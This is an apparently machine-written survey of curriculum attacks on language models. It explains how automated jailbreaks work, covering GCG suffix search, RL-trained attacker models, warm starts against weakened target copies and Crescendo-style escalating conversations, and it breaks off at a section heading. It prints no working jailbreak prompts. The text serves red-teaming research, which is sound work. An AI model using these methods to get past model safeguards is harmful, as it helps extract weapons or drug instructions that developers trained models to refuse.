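# Curriculum attacks on language models: intermediate targets of rising difficulty in automated jailbreaking

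## Automated jailbreaking and the problem of missing feedback

A curriculum attack is an automated method for finding inputs that make a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It first solves an easier version of the problem, then uses each solution as the starting point for a harder version, until it reaches the full request on the finished model. The name comes from curriculum learning, the machine learning practice of ordering training problems from easy to hard. The approach is of interest because the usual automated attacks, which start with the full request on the finished model, often make no progress when that model is well defended.

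### Safety tuning and jailbreaks

Large language models learn from text scraped from the internet, a good deal of it objectionable, so developers later train them to refuse harmful requests. This phase is called safety alignment or refusal training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate complete examples of good behaviour, while reinforcement learning gives it malicious prompts and rewards safe responses. A model that has gone through this phase is called safety-tuned. Many companies add further safeguards, such as classifiers that monitor conversations for harmful content.

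A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusal training. It may be a reworded request, a piece of role-play or a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) with no evident meaning. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. In prompt injection, a related attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Researchers train attackers for both in much the same way, and some of the clearest evidence on curricula comes from prompt injection.

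Developers search for these attacks themselves before release so they can fix what they find. This work is called red teaming, and people can do only so much of it by hand. Wallace and colleagues also argue for automating it because collections of known attacks are small, so a model trained to resist them can overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. To address this, OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. The company has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and in one prompt-injection test GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had.

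### Access, judges and success rates

An attacker's options depend first on access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The attacker can also alter the model, for instance to make a copy that refuses fewer requests. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read replies. Some interfaces fall in between because they also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce particular tokens. Terminology for this last case varies. Wallace and colleagues call their setting black-box, although GPT-Red often receives the target's token likelihoods.

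Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, state the attacker's goal compactly. Given a harmful request $R$, find a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}.$$

The judge is usually another language model working from a written rubric, and results depend heavily on what the rubric counts as success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted an attack as successful if the target made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter standard for requests about weapons materials, explosives and illicit drugs. Its judge scores each response from 0 to 100, gives no credit for merely failing to refuse, and counts only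 a score of 100 as a success.

To check how much the choice of judge affected the verdict, Burzyński and colleagues also had five other models rescore a sample of their results. Any two judges agreed on pass or fail in 77.7 to 89.6% of cases, and the original judge agreed with itself 92.9% of the time on a second run. Small gaps between methods therefore call for some caution, and success rates from papers that used different judges are not directly comparable.

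The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and ASR@10 is the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, so pass@1 and ASR@1 both describe a single attempt. The number of attempts matters a great deal because an attack that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at every test case would have an ASR@10 of about 40%.

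### Searching for a prompt

One kind of direct optimisation leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix that makes the model comply when appended to the request. Zou and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

A search needs a number to improve, and "the model complied" is an awkward one, since a harmful request has many possible compliant answers. GCG uses a proxy. The attacker chooses a short affirmative opening that restates the request, and the search tries to make the model begin its reply that way. Zou and colleagues found that a model which starts by agreeing tends to carry on and supply the content. For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and a chosen opening $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H)$ of $H$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the opening:

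$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_h \mid x, s, y^*_{<h}).$$

A lower loss means that the model is more likely to open with the chosen words. Because a suffix consists of discrete tokens, the attacker cannot adjust it in small continuous steps, as one would the weights of a neural network. Trying every possible swap at every position would take far too much computation. GCG instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each position, which gives a linear estimate of how each replacement would change the loss. It shortlists the most promising replacements at every position, draws a random batch of candidate suffixes that each differ from the current one by a single swap, computes the true loss of each candidate, and keeps the best for the next round. The 2023 experiments used suffixes of 20 tokens, shortlists of 256 replacements,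 batches of 512 candidates and 500 rounds, or roughly a quarter of a million evaluations of the target for one suffix.

Attacking one harmful task at a time, GCG succeeded on 99% of tasks against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open-weight models. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones. With several suffixes to try, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of tasks against GPT-3.5 and 46.9% against GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude 2. All of these models are now several generations old.

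Random token search needs only a model's log-probabilities, not its gradients. In the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues used, the attacker changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability of an affirmative first word. This repeats for up to 10,000 iterations. As part of a larger attack, the search helped reach a 100% success rate on a set of 50 requests against many leading models of 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge. Much of that success came from a hand-written prompt template, and for the Llama models the search began from a suffix that had already succeeded on an easier request.

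GCG and its relatives now serve mostly as research tools. Wallace and colleagues write that these methods use many queries, often require white-box access, and produce attacks that transfer poorly to new models and settings. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that small models were still vulnerable to suffix attacks while larger ones resisted them, but the study's computing budget was modest and a longer search might have done better.

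### Training an attacker model

The other kind of direct optimisation trains a model to write the attacks. An attacker model reads a description of the behaviour wanted and writes a prompt. The target answers it. A judge scores the answer, and the score becomes the attacker's reward. Training updates only the attacker, while the target and the judge stay fixed. If $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker with parameters $\theta$, $M$ the target and $S_r(x, y)$ the judge's score under rubric $r$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$, the objective is to choose $\theta$ so as to maximise

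$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid r),\; y \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x)}\big[S_r(x, y)\big],$$

the average score over the prompts that the attacker writes and the responses that the target gives.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that this loop suits black-box targets because it needs only the target's output. The loop also produces a reusable attacker that can write a fresh prompt for a new request in one pass, whereas GCG has to search again when a suffix does not transfer.

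A common learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), has the attacker write a group of $G$ prompts for the same task and compares each prompt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the above-average prompts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. These comparisons are the algorithm's only source of information about what makes a good attack.

### When every attempt fails

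Leading models have become much harder to jailbreak, at least where their developers have focused their efforts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Expert testers needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological-misuse requests to the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The Institute had still jailbroken every system it had tested. Its researcher Xander Davies attributed the progress more to targeted investment in safeguards than to smarter models, and protection is therefore uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

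The 2026 evidence is similar. The Decoder reported that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for malicious cyber requests. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of attacks that reliably obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated 14,000 dollars, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested. OpenAI has since described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and those of outside testers.

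Automated attacks still work. Franco (2026) ran an automated campaign of 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories, and a panel of judges confirmed 1,620 harmful completions from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Most of the apparent conflict with the leaderboard probably arises because Franco counted individual harmful answers in every category, whereas the leaderboard required a reliable jailbreak in the most heavily defended areas. Direct optimisation gets too little feedback in those areas and against the strongest targets.

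Prompt search gets some feedback, but not enough. GCG's loss is continuous, so the search can nearly always find a swap that lowers it slightly, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily bring a jailbreak closer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss separately for each token of the target opening and found that the first token was the hard one. This makes sense, because the first token is where the model either starts to refuse or does not. The GCG loss weights all the tokens equally, so progress on the easier ones can hide a lack of progress on the first. In their tests, GCG succeeded on 19.5% of held-out tasks against Llama-2-chat, compared with 69 to 84% against three other models of the same size.

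If a target opens almost every reply with a refusal, all the candidates in a batch may leave the compliant first word very unlikely. Ranking them then gives the search little information, and the gradient used to shortlist them is only a rough guide. If the interface returns only text, the search loses even this ranking because the refusals look alike. Andriushchenko and colleagues had this problem with the Claude models, which did not expose log-probabilities, and had to use other methods.

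In reinforcement learning, the feedback can disappear entirely. Suppose the attacker writes 64 prompts and the target refuses every one. Every reward is zero, so no prompt scores above or below the group average, and the attacker learns nothing even if some prompts came closer to succeeding than others. Researchers call a reward that is zero on almost every attempt a sparse reward. To learn, the attacker needs a group with at least one success and at least one failure, which Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call an informative group in *Climbing the Hill*. The chance of drawing such a group shrinks towards zero along with the attacker's success rate.

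Yin and colleagues showed that training a prompt injection attacker can fail completely. They trained a small attacker directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, using two existing reinforcement learning methods designed for sparse rewards. Neither method produced a single success against either target, even with ten attempts at each of 560 test cases. One of the methods, PISmith, gives extra weight to rare successes and keeps the attacker exploring in the meantime, but this doesn't help when there are no successes to weight. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

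The same thing happens with jailbreaks, at least on hard tasks. Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers directly against two open-weight models, one of which they tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each of these three set-ups had four prohibited tasks. The trained attackers' average success rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations and 16% in the other, a drug-synthesis task. The attackers had even received a little extra training beforehand, because they often refused to write attack prompts without it. However, Burzyński and colleagues chose tasks on which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed, so the result applies to hard cases and not to jailbreaking in general. When they trained one attacker on a mixture of eight tasks, direct training did well against one of the two models.

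Graded feedback may ease the problem where the judge can supply it. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) compares sparse rewards with dense ones, which give the attacker a more continuous signal. Dense rewards worked better against small Llama models, which refuse more often, while sparse rewards worked better against Qwen and Tiny-aya models. The paper hypothesizes that this is because stronger targets provide infrequent feedback. Graded scores don't help when every answer is a flat refusal and gets the lowest score. Making more attempts against the same target is another remedy, but it works only if one of them eventually succeeds.

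## What counts as a curriculum attack

A curriculum attack gets round the lack of feedback by starting from a problem that the attacker can already solve. Many other attacks also begin with something easy, so the term needs a fairly strict definition. A curriculum attack meets four conditions:

1. The attacker works through an ordered sequence of two or more objectives.
2. Each objective is harder than the one before it.
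3. The attacker begins each new objective from the solution to the previous one, which is called a warm start.
4. The last objective is the original one, with the full request, the unmodified target and the original standard of success.

The objectives before the last are the intermediate targets. A curriculum of $K$ steps has $K+1$ objectives, and it is convenient to number them backwards, $J_K, J_{K-1}, \dots, J_0$, so that $J_0$ is the original. Let $J_k(x)$ be the success score of an attack $x$ on objective $k$, and let $x_k$ be the attacker's solution. The search for $x_{k-1}$ then starts at $x_k$ and stops when

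$$J_{k-1}(x_{k-1}) \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker sets in advance. The solution only has to be good enough to move on. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, take the same view of suffix search and aim for a loss below a chosen level, not the lowest possible loss. Depending on the method, $x$ may be a suffix, a whole prompt or the weights of an attacker model.

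"Harder" also needs a measure. A simple one is the success rate of a fixed attacker that starts from scratch, which should fall from each objective to the next. Burzyński and colleagues made a similar check on their sequence of weakened targets and found that refusal rates rose smoothly towards the original model. (They use "warm start" in a different sense, for the extra training that they gave their directly trained attackers beforehand.)

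These conditions rule out ordinary trial and improvement. GCG carries its best suffix from each round into the next, but its objective stays the same. The objective also stays the same when a language model keeps rewriting a failed prompt. A test that puts increasingly hard requests to a model doesn't qualify if each attempt starts afresh, and neither does an attack that stops at an easier request or a weakened model.

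### What an attacker can vary

An attacker can make four parts of the problem easier:

- The request. The search can begin with a request that the target is less reluctant to answer, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did when they reused a successful suffix against the Llama models.
- The required output. The judge can accept a partial answer at first, or the search can aim for a shorter piece of the reply.
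- The constraints on the prompt. The attacker can start with few limits and tighten them gradually.
- The target model. A copy that refuses less often can stand in for the original.

The method used by Burzyński and colleagues clearly meets all four conditions. It changes only the target, while the task and the judge stay the same. The attacker first trains against a weakened copy of the original model that rarely refuses. When the average score of a group of attempts reaches the threshold, the attacker moves on to a slightly less weakened copy, and so on until it faces the original model. It keeps what it has learned from each stage to the next.

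What an attacker varies depends partly on their access to the model. Weakening the target requires white-box access, but an attacker with only black-box access can still start with a milder request.

### Where the idea comes from

Curriculum attacks draw on three older ideas. The first is that neural networks, like students, may learn better from examples in a sensible order. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed and named this idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of geometric shapes, starting with regular shapes such as squares and circles and then moving on to a more varied set that included rectangles and ellipses. It did better on the varied set than a network trained on that set from the start.

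The second idea is the homotopy, or continuation, method from optimisation. To minimise a difficult function $f$, mathematicians choose an easy function $g$ and connect it to $f$ through a family of functions $H(x, t)$, where $H(x,0) = g(x)$ and $H(x,1) = f(x)$. They solve the easy problem, then increase $t$ in small steps, starting each new problem from the previous solution. Wang and colleagues give the example of the interior-point method, which replaces hard constraints with soft ones and then gradually hardens them.

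For example, suppose the task is to make $x$ as small as possible without letting it fall below 1. The method instead minimises $x - \mu \log(x - 1)$, where the second term is a penalty that grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1. The minimum is at $x = 1 + \mu$. With $\mu$ at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the solutions are 2, 1.1 and 1.01, and each is a good starting point for finding the next. Bengio and colleagues suggested that curriculum learning could be understood as a continuation method.

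The third idea, the reverse curriculum, addresses sparse rewards in reinforcement learning. Carlos Florensa and colleagues described it in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one task, a robot arm had to fit a ring over a peg and was rewarded only for finishing. An arm that starts far from the peg and moves at random almost never finishes, so it learns little. The researchers started the arm close to the finished position and moved the starting point farther away as it improved. They favoured starting points from which the arm sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which are much like the informative group that a jailbreak attacker needs.

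The three ideas differ in what they change. Bengio and colleagues changed the examples, homotopy methods change the function, and Florensa and colleagues changed the starting position but kept the goal fixed. Attacks on weakened copies of a target are closest to homotopy, because a copy's weights can be moved towards the original's in small steps.

### Borderline cases

Several well-known attacks look like curricula. The table shows how four of them fare against the definition.

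| Method | Ordered sequence | Rising difficulty | Warm start | Original objective last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with requests added one at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is one suffix for all of them |
| Parts of a request put in separate sessions | Not necessarily | No | No | No |
| A conversation that escalates | Yes | Usually | Yes, through the conversation history | Yes, if it ends with the full harmful output |
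| A substitute reward on the original target | No | No | No | Only one objective |

The first case comes from the original GCG paper. As well as suffixes for single requests, Zou and colleagues looked for a universal suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. The search begins with one request. Once it has a suffix that works, it adds a second request and continues from the same suffix, now minimising the sum of the two losses. In general, with $m$ requests in play and $\mathcal{L}_j$ as the GCG loss for request $j$, the search minimises

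$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(s),$$

and $m$ goes up by one each time the suffix $s$ succeeds on every request so far.

The requests need not be in order of difficulty. Any suffix that works on the first $m+1$ requests also works on the first $m$, so each new objective is at least as hard as the last, and normally harder. The method therefore meets all four conditions if the original goal is a universal suffix. If the attacker only wanted an answer to the last request, the earlier ones would be intermediate targets whose difficulty need not rise.

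Zou and colleagues write that adding requests in this way worked better than optimising for all of them from the start. Their main results don't isolate this effect, because they compare GCG with other ways of choosing tokens, but one pair of figures is suggestive. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches succeeded on 56% of requests. A single universal suffix, which one would expect to be harder to find, succeeded on 88% of its 25 training requests and 84% of 100 new ones. But each round of the universal search also takes more computation, and having many requests may help in any order, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to the curriculum alone.

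Splitting a request into parts is a different kind of attack. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, describes attacks that divide a prohibited task into harmless-looking pieces, put each piece to the model in a separate session and combine the answers outside it. One such method divides a programming task into functions and then assembles the code. The pieces don't have to get harder, and no session builds on an earlier answer. The target never receives the original request, so the attack can succeed without a prompt that would overcome the model's refusal of the whole task. Some versions put the pieces in order within one conversation, which is closer to escalation.

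A substitute reward makes progress easier to measure but does not add stages. The propensity bound, for instance, rewards an attacker for an estimate of how likely the original target is to comply, and this objective stays the same throughout training. Training on a mixture of tasks does not add stages either. An attacker may learn from the easy tasks first and so follow what Burzyński and colleagues, citing earlier work, call a natural curriculum, but nobody has ordered the tasks, and all of them are present from the start.

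### Conversations that escalate

Escalating conversations are the hardest case to classify. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack uses ordinary-looking messages, starting with a harmless question related to the task and moving towards the harmful output in small steps. Each message refers to what the model has just written, so the attacker rarely has to state the harmful request outright.

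The conversation history provides the warm start. Russinovich and colleagues tested its importance with a three-message conversation that led Llama-2 70B to write profanity. They measured the probability that the model would begin its last reply with a word of agreement rather than a refusal. The probability was 99.9% with both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last message named the profanity directly instead of referring back to the model's own words. This was one mild task on one model, but it shows that earlier answers can make a model much more likely to accept a later request.

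Crescendo meets the four conditions if each message asks for more than the last and the conversation ends with the full harmful output. Its earlier messages stay in the input and influence the target directly, unlike the intermediate steps in the other curricula. When GCG adds requests one at a time, for example, the earlier suffixes are only steps in the search, and the final suffix works without them. Evidence that escalation weakens a model's refusals is therefore weak evidence about whether easier problems help an attacker search or learn.

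Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack with GPT-4 as the attacker. Each run allowed up to ten rounds. When the target refused, the program deleted the question from the target's history and tried a new wording, up to ten times in all. They made ten runs on each of 50 harmful tasks and compared the results with four other attacks. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 40.0% for the next best attack. Against Gemini-Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 42.4%.

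The paper gives Crescendo's advantage as 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and 49 to 71% on Gemini-Pro, with each gap calculated as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the gaps were about 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini-Pro.

### Escalation compared with repeated attempts

An escalating conversation gives the attacker several chances to succeed, and so does repeating a single-message attack. A fair comparison has to allow both the same number of messages.

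The Crescendo results show how much a comparison can depend on whether attempts are counted by run or by message. Many-shot jailbreaking, a rival attack that fills a single long prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded in 37.0% of runs against GPT-4, but on 86.0% of tasks at least once in ten runs. Crescendo reached 98.0% over ten runs, each of which could use about ten rounds. Ten many-shot prompts take about as many messages as one full Crescendo run, so with the number of messages roughly equal, many-shot jailbreaking leads by 86.0% to 56.2%. This comparison is rough, since the many-shot prompts were extremely long and some Crescendo runs may have needed few messages.

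Later comparisons often have the same problem. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for attacks of up to five turns, against 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to adaptation and gradual steering. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The rate would be lower if some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, but extra attempts alone could still explain much of the gain.

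*MultiBreak* (2026) also finds that multi-turn attacks succeed more often, but it compares one single-turn attempt with one multi-turn attempt, which contains several messages. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tried each prompt only once and acknowledges that chance may have affected the size of the gap, though it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for people conducting multi-turn attacks and below 10% for automated single-turn attacks on strong defences, but these attacks differ in both the attacker and the number of turns.

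Larger gaps are harder to explain by retries. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of runs, whereas a range of single-turn attacks had averaged 3.8% in earlier work. Each run allowed ten turns and ten backtracks, and if 20 attempts each had an independent 3.8% chance, at least one would succeed about 54% of the time. Successes probably cluster on a few tasks, though, so retries alone would succeed less often than that and escalation would still have a real advantage. However, the two figures come from different experiments, and the automated scorer sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as success.

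Li and colleagues more directly compared asking for the harmful output once, asking repeatedly with small changes of wording, and using an attack called Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as the escalating ones.

| Target | Single request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
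| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation outperformed repeated requests by a wide margin on all four models, but the repeated requests were a weak baseline. They were all made in one conversation, so the target's earlier refusals stayed in its context, which often makes a model more likely to keep refusing. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran conversations of up to ten rounds with three frontier models and found that the unsuccessful conversations tended to settle into refusals by rounds six to ten. Fresh conversations with more varied wording would have been a better test of repeated attempts.

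In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested rising difficulty by keeping the number of turns the same and changing only the preliminary questions, which either rose steadily in harmfulness, stayed mild or came in random order. The rising order was best or joint best on all seven models. Against Llama-3, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for random order. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions did just as well as rising ones, while random order cut success from 96% or more to below 30%. For these weaker models, avoiding an alarming question too early seems to have been enough.

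The size of the steps mattered too, but a general rule about gradual progress would not have predicted the results. Four equal steps had the highest average success rate at the end, 90%, compared with 71 to 85% for six uneven schedules. Against Llama-3, however, a schedule with a pause followed by a large final jump reached 96%, while equal steps reached 68%. Another schedule paused in the same place but made its largest jump one step earlier, and it reached only 20%.

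Scoring may also have inflated the apparent benefit of escalation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests and rescored the results with three judges. Foot-in-the-Door, the attack Li and colleagues used, had a success rate of 86.8% against GPT-4o under its own judge, but only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%. Gradual conversations often produce partial answers, which a lenient judge can count as successes.

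Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the attacks depended on extra searching by cutting the limit from 50 exchanges with the target to ten and prohibiting restarts. Three of the five attacks became much less successful. Against GPT-5, for example, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% under its own judge. Crescendo's barely changed, at about 24% before and 25% after, so its gradual approach evidently doesn't need many exchanges or restarts. The study compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so it can't show whether Crescendo would beat the same number of single messages.

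Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing prompts with another attack's methods for revising failed prompts and deciding when to restart. They found that repeated runs of one strategy did about as well as a prepared list of different strategies. Random variation between runs was enough to find new approaches. An attacker can therefore use escalation and repeated sampling together.

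Several recent studies find that successful multi-turn attacks usually succeed within the first turn or two. In Owiredu-Ashley's test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, four of 15 conversations led to a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The fourth took two rounds and depended on a new justification for the request. The sample is tiny, and the attacker had trained only on single-message attacks. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns across four targets, although its training explicitly rewarded early success.

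*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, which repeatedly rewrites prompts and explores branching sets of revisions. Of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, so many jailbreaks need no escalation. But these were the easier cases, and they don't show whether a gradual approach would have worked on the requests that the models kept refusing, where a curriculum could help most.

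## Why intermediate targets should help, and where the argument can fail

The case for using a curriculum rests on four premises:

1. The original target gives the attacker almost no feedback.
2. An easier version gives some.
3. Solving the easier version raises the attacker's chance of success on the next one.
4. The whole chain costs less than direct search.

Finding an easier version that gives feedback is rarely difficult, since almost any attacker can get some request past some model. It is harder to find one that teaches the attacker enough for later stages to justify the effort spent on it.

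### How much feedback a target gives

Suppose that an attacker makes $G$ independent attempts at one task and that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. All of them fail with probability $(1-s)^G$, and all of them succeed with probability $s^G$. In every other case the group contains at least one success and one failure, so the probability that it is informative is

$$1-(1-s)^G-s^G.$$

For groups of 64 attempts, the formula gives these values:

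| Success probability of one attempt | Probability that a group of 64 is informative |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.006% |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.999 | 6% |

At a success probability of 0.0001, only about one group in 157 gives the attacker anything to learn from. At 0.01, nearly half do, which is enough for the attacker to train. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because when $s$ is very small, the probability that a group contains a success is close to $Gs$, so doubling the group size doubles both that probability and the number of attempts. A target can also be too easy, since an attacker that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 gets informative groups no more often than one that succeeds once in 1,000.

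An average success rate doesn't show how many groups are informative. For example, suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of its attempts across many tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, 99.9% of its groups are informative. If it always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, none are. Yin and colleagues therefore compute the probability that a group is informative for each task, then average these probabilities. The average should exceed some minimum at the start of every stage. In practice, they use a check that takes less computation and proceed if the attacker has any success against the next target. This check would miss the second case, though such a clean split is unlikely.

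Informative groups also differ in how much they teach. In the common form of GRPO, the attacker's training algorithm divides each prompt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, and the result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that prompt. *Actor-Curator* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems for language models, works out the average size of the advantage when a share $p$ of the group succeeds:

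$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The average size of the advantage is largest, at 1, when half the attempts succeed. With one success among 64, the successful prompt has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13, for an average size of 0.25. A single success therefore still gives a substantial training signal, but a target that the attacker beats half the time gives a stronger one. The formula measures only the strength of this signal, not whether training on it will help against the original target.

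A harmless puzzle provides some evidence on what happens when a model has no successes to learn from. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a written list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never solved it before training. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three methods meant to cope with scarce rewards. All four failed completely on the hard version but worked on one with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model already solved about 20% of the time.

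VinePPO, one of the failed methods, scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. It estimates that chance by letting the model finish the answer several times. None of those attempts succeeded, so the estimate was zero before and after every step, and no step earned credit. An attacker whose partial credit depends on eventual success would have the same problem. Another method took its step scores from a second model that could already solve the puzzle. About half the steps then had a non-zero score, but the first model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. Some feedback is necessary, but the feedback also has to suit what the learner can currently do.

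Adding easier puzzles did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh filled half the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the ten-by-ten version under ordinary reinforcement learning. This was strictly a mixture rather than a curriculum, but it supports the claim that easier problems can make training succeed where it would otherwise get no feedback.

### Whether success carries over

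In the homotopy argument, neighbouring problems have overlapping solutions. Wang and colleagues apply this to a chain of models, each one training update away from the next. Nearly the same suffixes should bring the loss below the chosen level on adjacent models, so a search that starts with a suffix that works on one model should need little further optimisation on the next.

A simple calculation shows how much this could be worth. Let $S_k$ be the set of attacks that succeed on objective $J_k$, and suppose that any attack that works on a harder objective also works on all the easier ones. The sets then lie one inside another, with the attacks that work on the original target in the middle. The chance that a randomly drawn attack succeeds on the original is

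$$P(S_0)=P(S_K)\,P(S_{K-1}\mid S_K)\cdots P(S_0\mid S_1).$$

The product of several moderate probabilities can be very small. For example, five factors of about 0.063 each multiply to about one in a million. A curriculum lets the attacker work on the factors one at a time, whereas direct search succeeds only when all the corresponding steps succeed in the same attempt.

The calculation assumes that the attacker draws evenly from all the attacks that work at each stage. A trained attacker doesn't, because reinforcement learning makes whatever has worked more likely, and the attacker may settle on a few kinds of prompt. If those prompts all fail on the next objective, the attacker starts the next stage with no working attacks, however large the overlap between the two stages' sets of working attacks. A prompt search carries over even less, often just a single suffix.

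Solutions can also jump. Consider the family of functions

$$H(x,t)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3(1-2t)x,$$

and suppose that success means finding a value below zero. Each function has two valleys, one near $x=-1$ and one near $x=1$. At $t=0$ the left valley is the deeper, with a lowest value of about −0.31, and a search that starts there succeeds at once. As $t$ increases, the left valley rises and the right one sinks. Halfway along they are level. At $t=1$ the bottom of the left valley has risen to about 0.29, while the right one has fallen to about −0.31. A search that follows the left valley in small steps is still there at the end, and it has failed. Smaller steps would not help, because the solution that works at the end lies on the other side of a ridge.

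The equivalent in jailbreaking would be a target that is vulnerable to one kind of attack when weakened but only to a quite different kind at full strength. The attacker would become very good at the first kind and have no reason to try the second.

An easier target can also give plenty of feedback and still not help, if the attacker learns to exploit something that exists only in the easy version. Prakash and Buvanesh saw this when they changed which easy puzzles they mixed in. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help with the ten-by-ten version, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which is enough when there are only two. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection and never learned to back out of a wrong turn. In both cases the training reward levelled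 off at about 0.5, as one would expect if the model solved all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

The five-by-five graphs required the same search as the hard version on a smaller scale. A model trained only on these reached about 65% accuracy on the ten-by-ten graphs. It is fairly easy to see afterwards why one easy version of this puzzle taught the right skill and another did not. This is much harder to predict for a jailbreak, because nobody fully understands why a given prompt works. For instance, a heavily weakened model might comply with a blunt request and reward the attacker for prompts that would never get past the original model. Yin and colleagues found that some sequences of increasingly robust models prepare an attacker for the final target, while others leave it with almost no successes there.

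### What continuation theory guarantees

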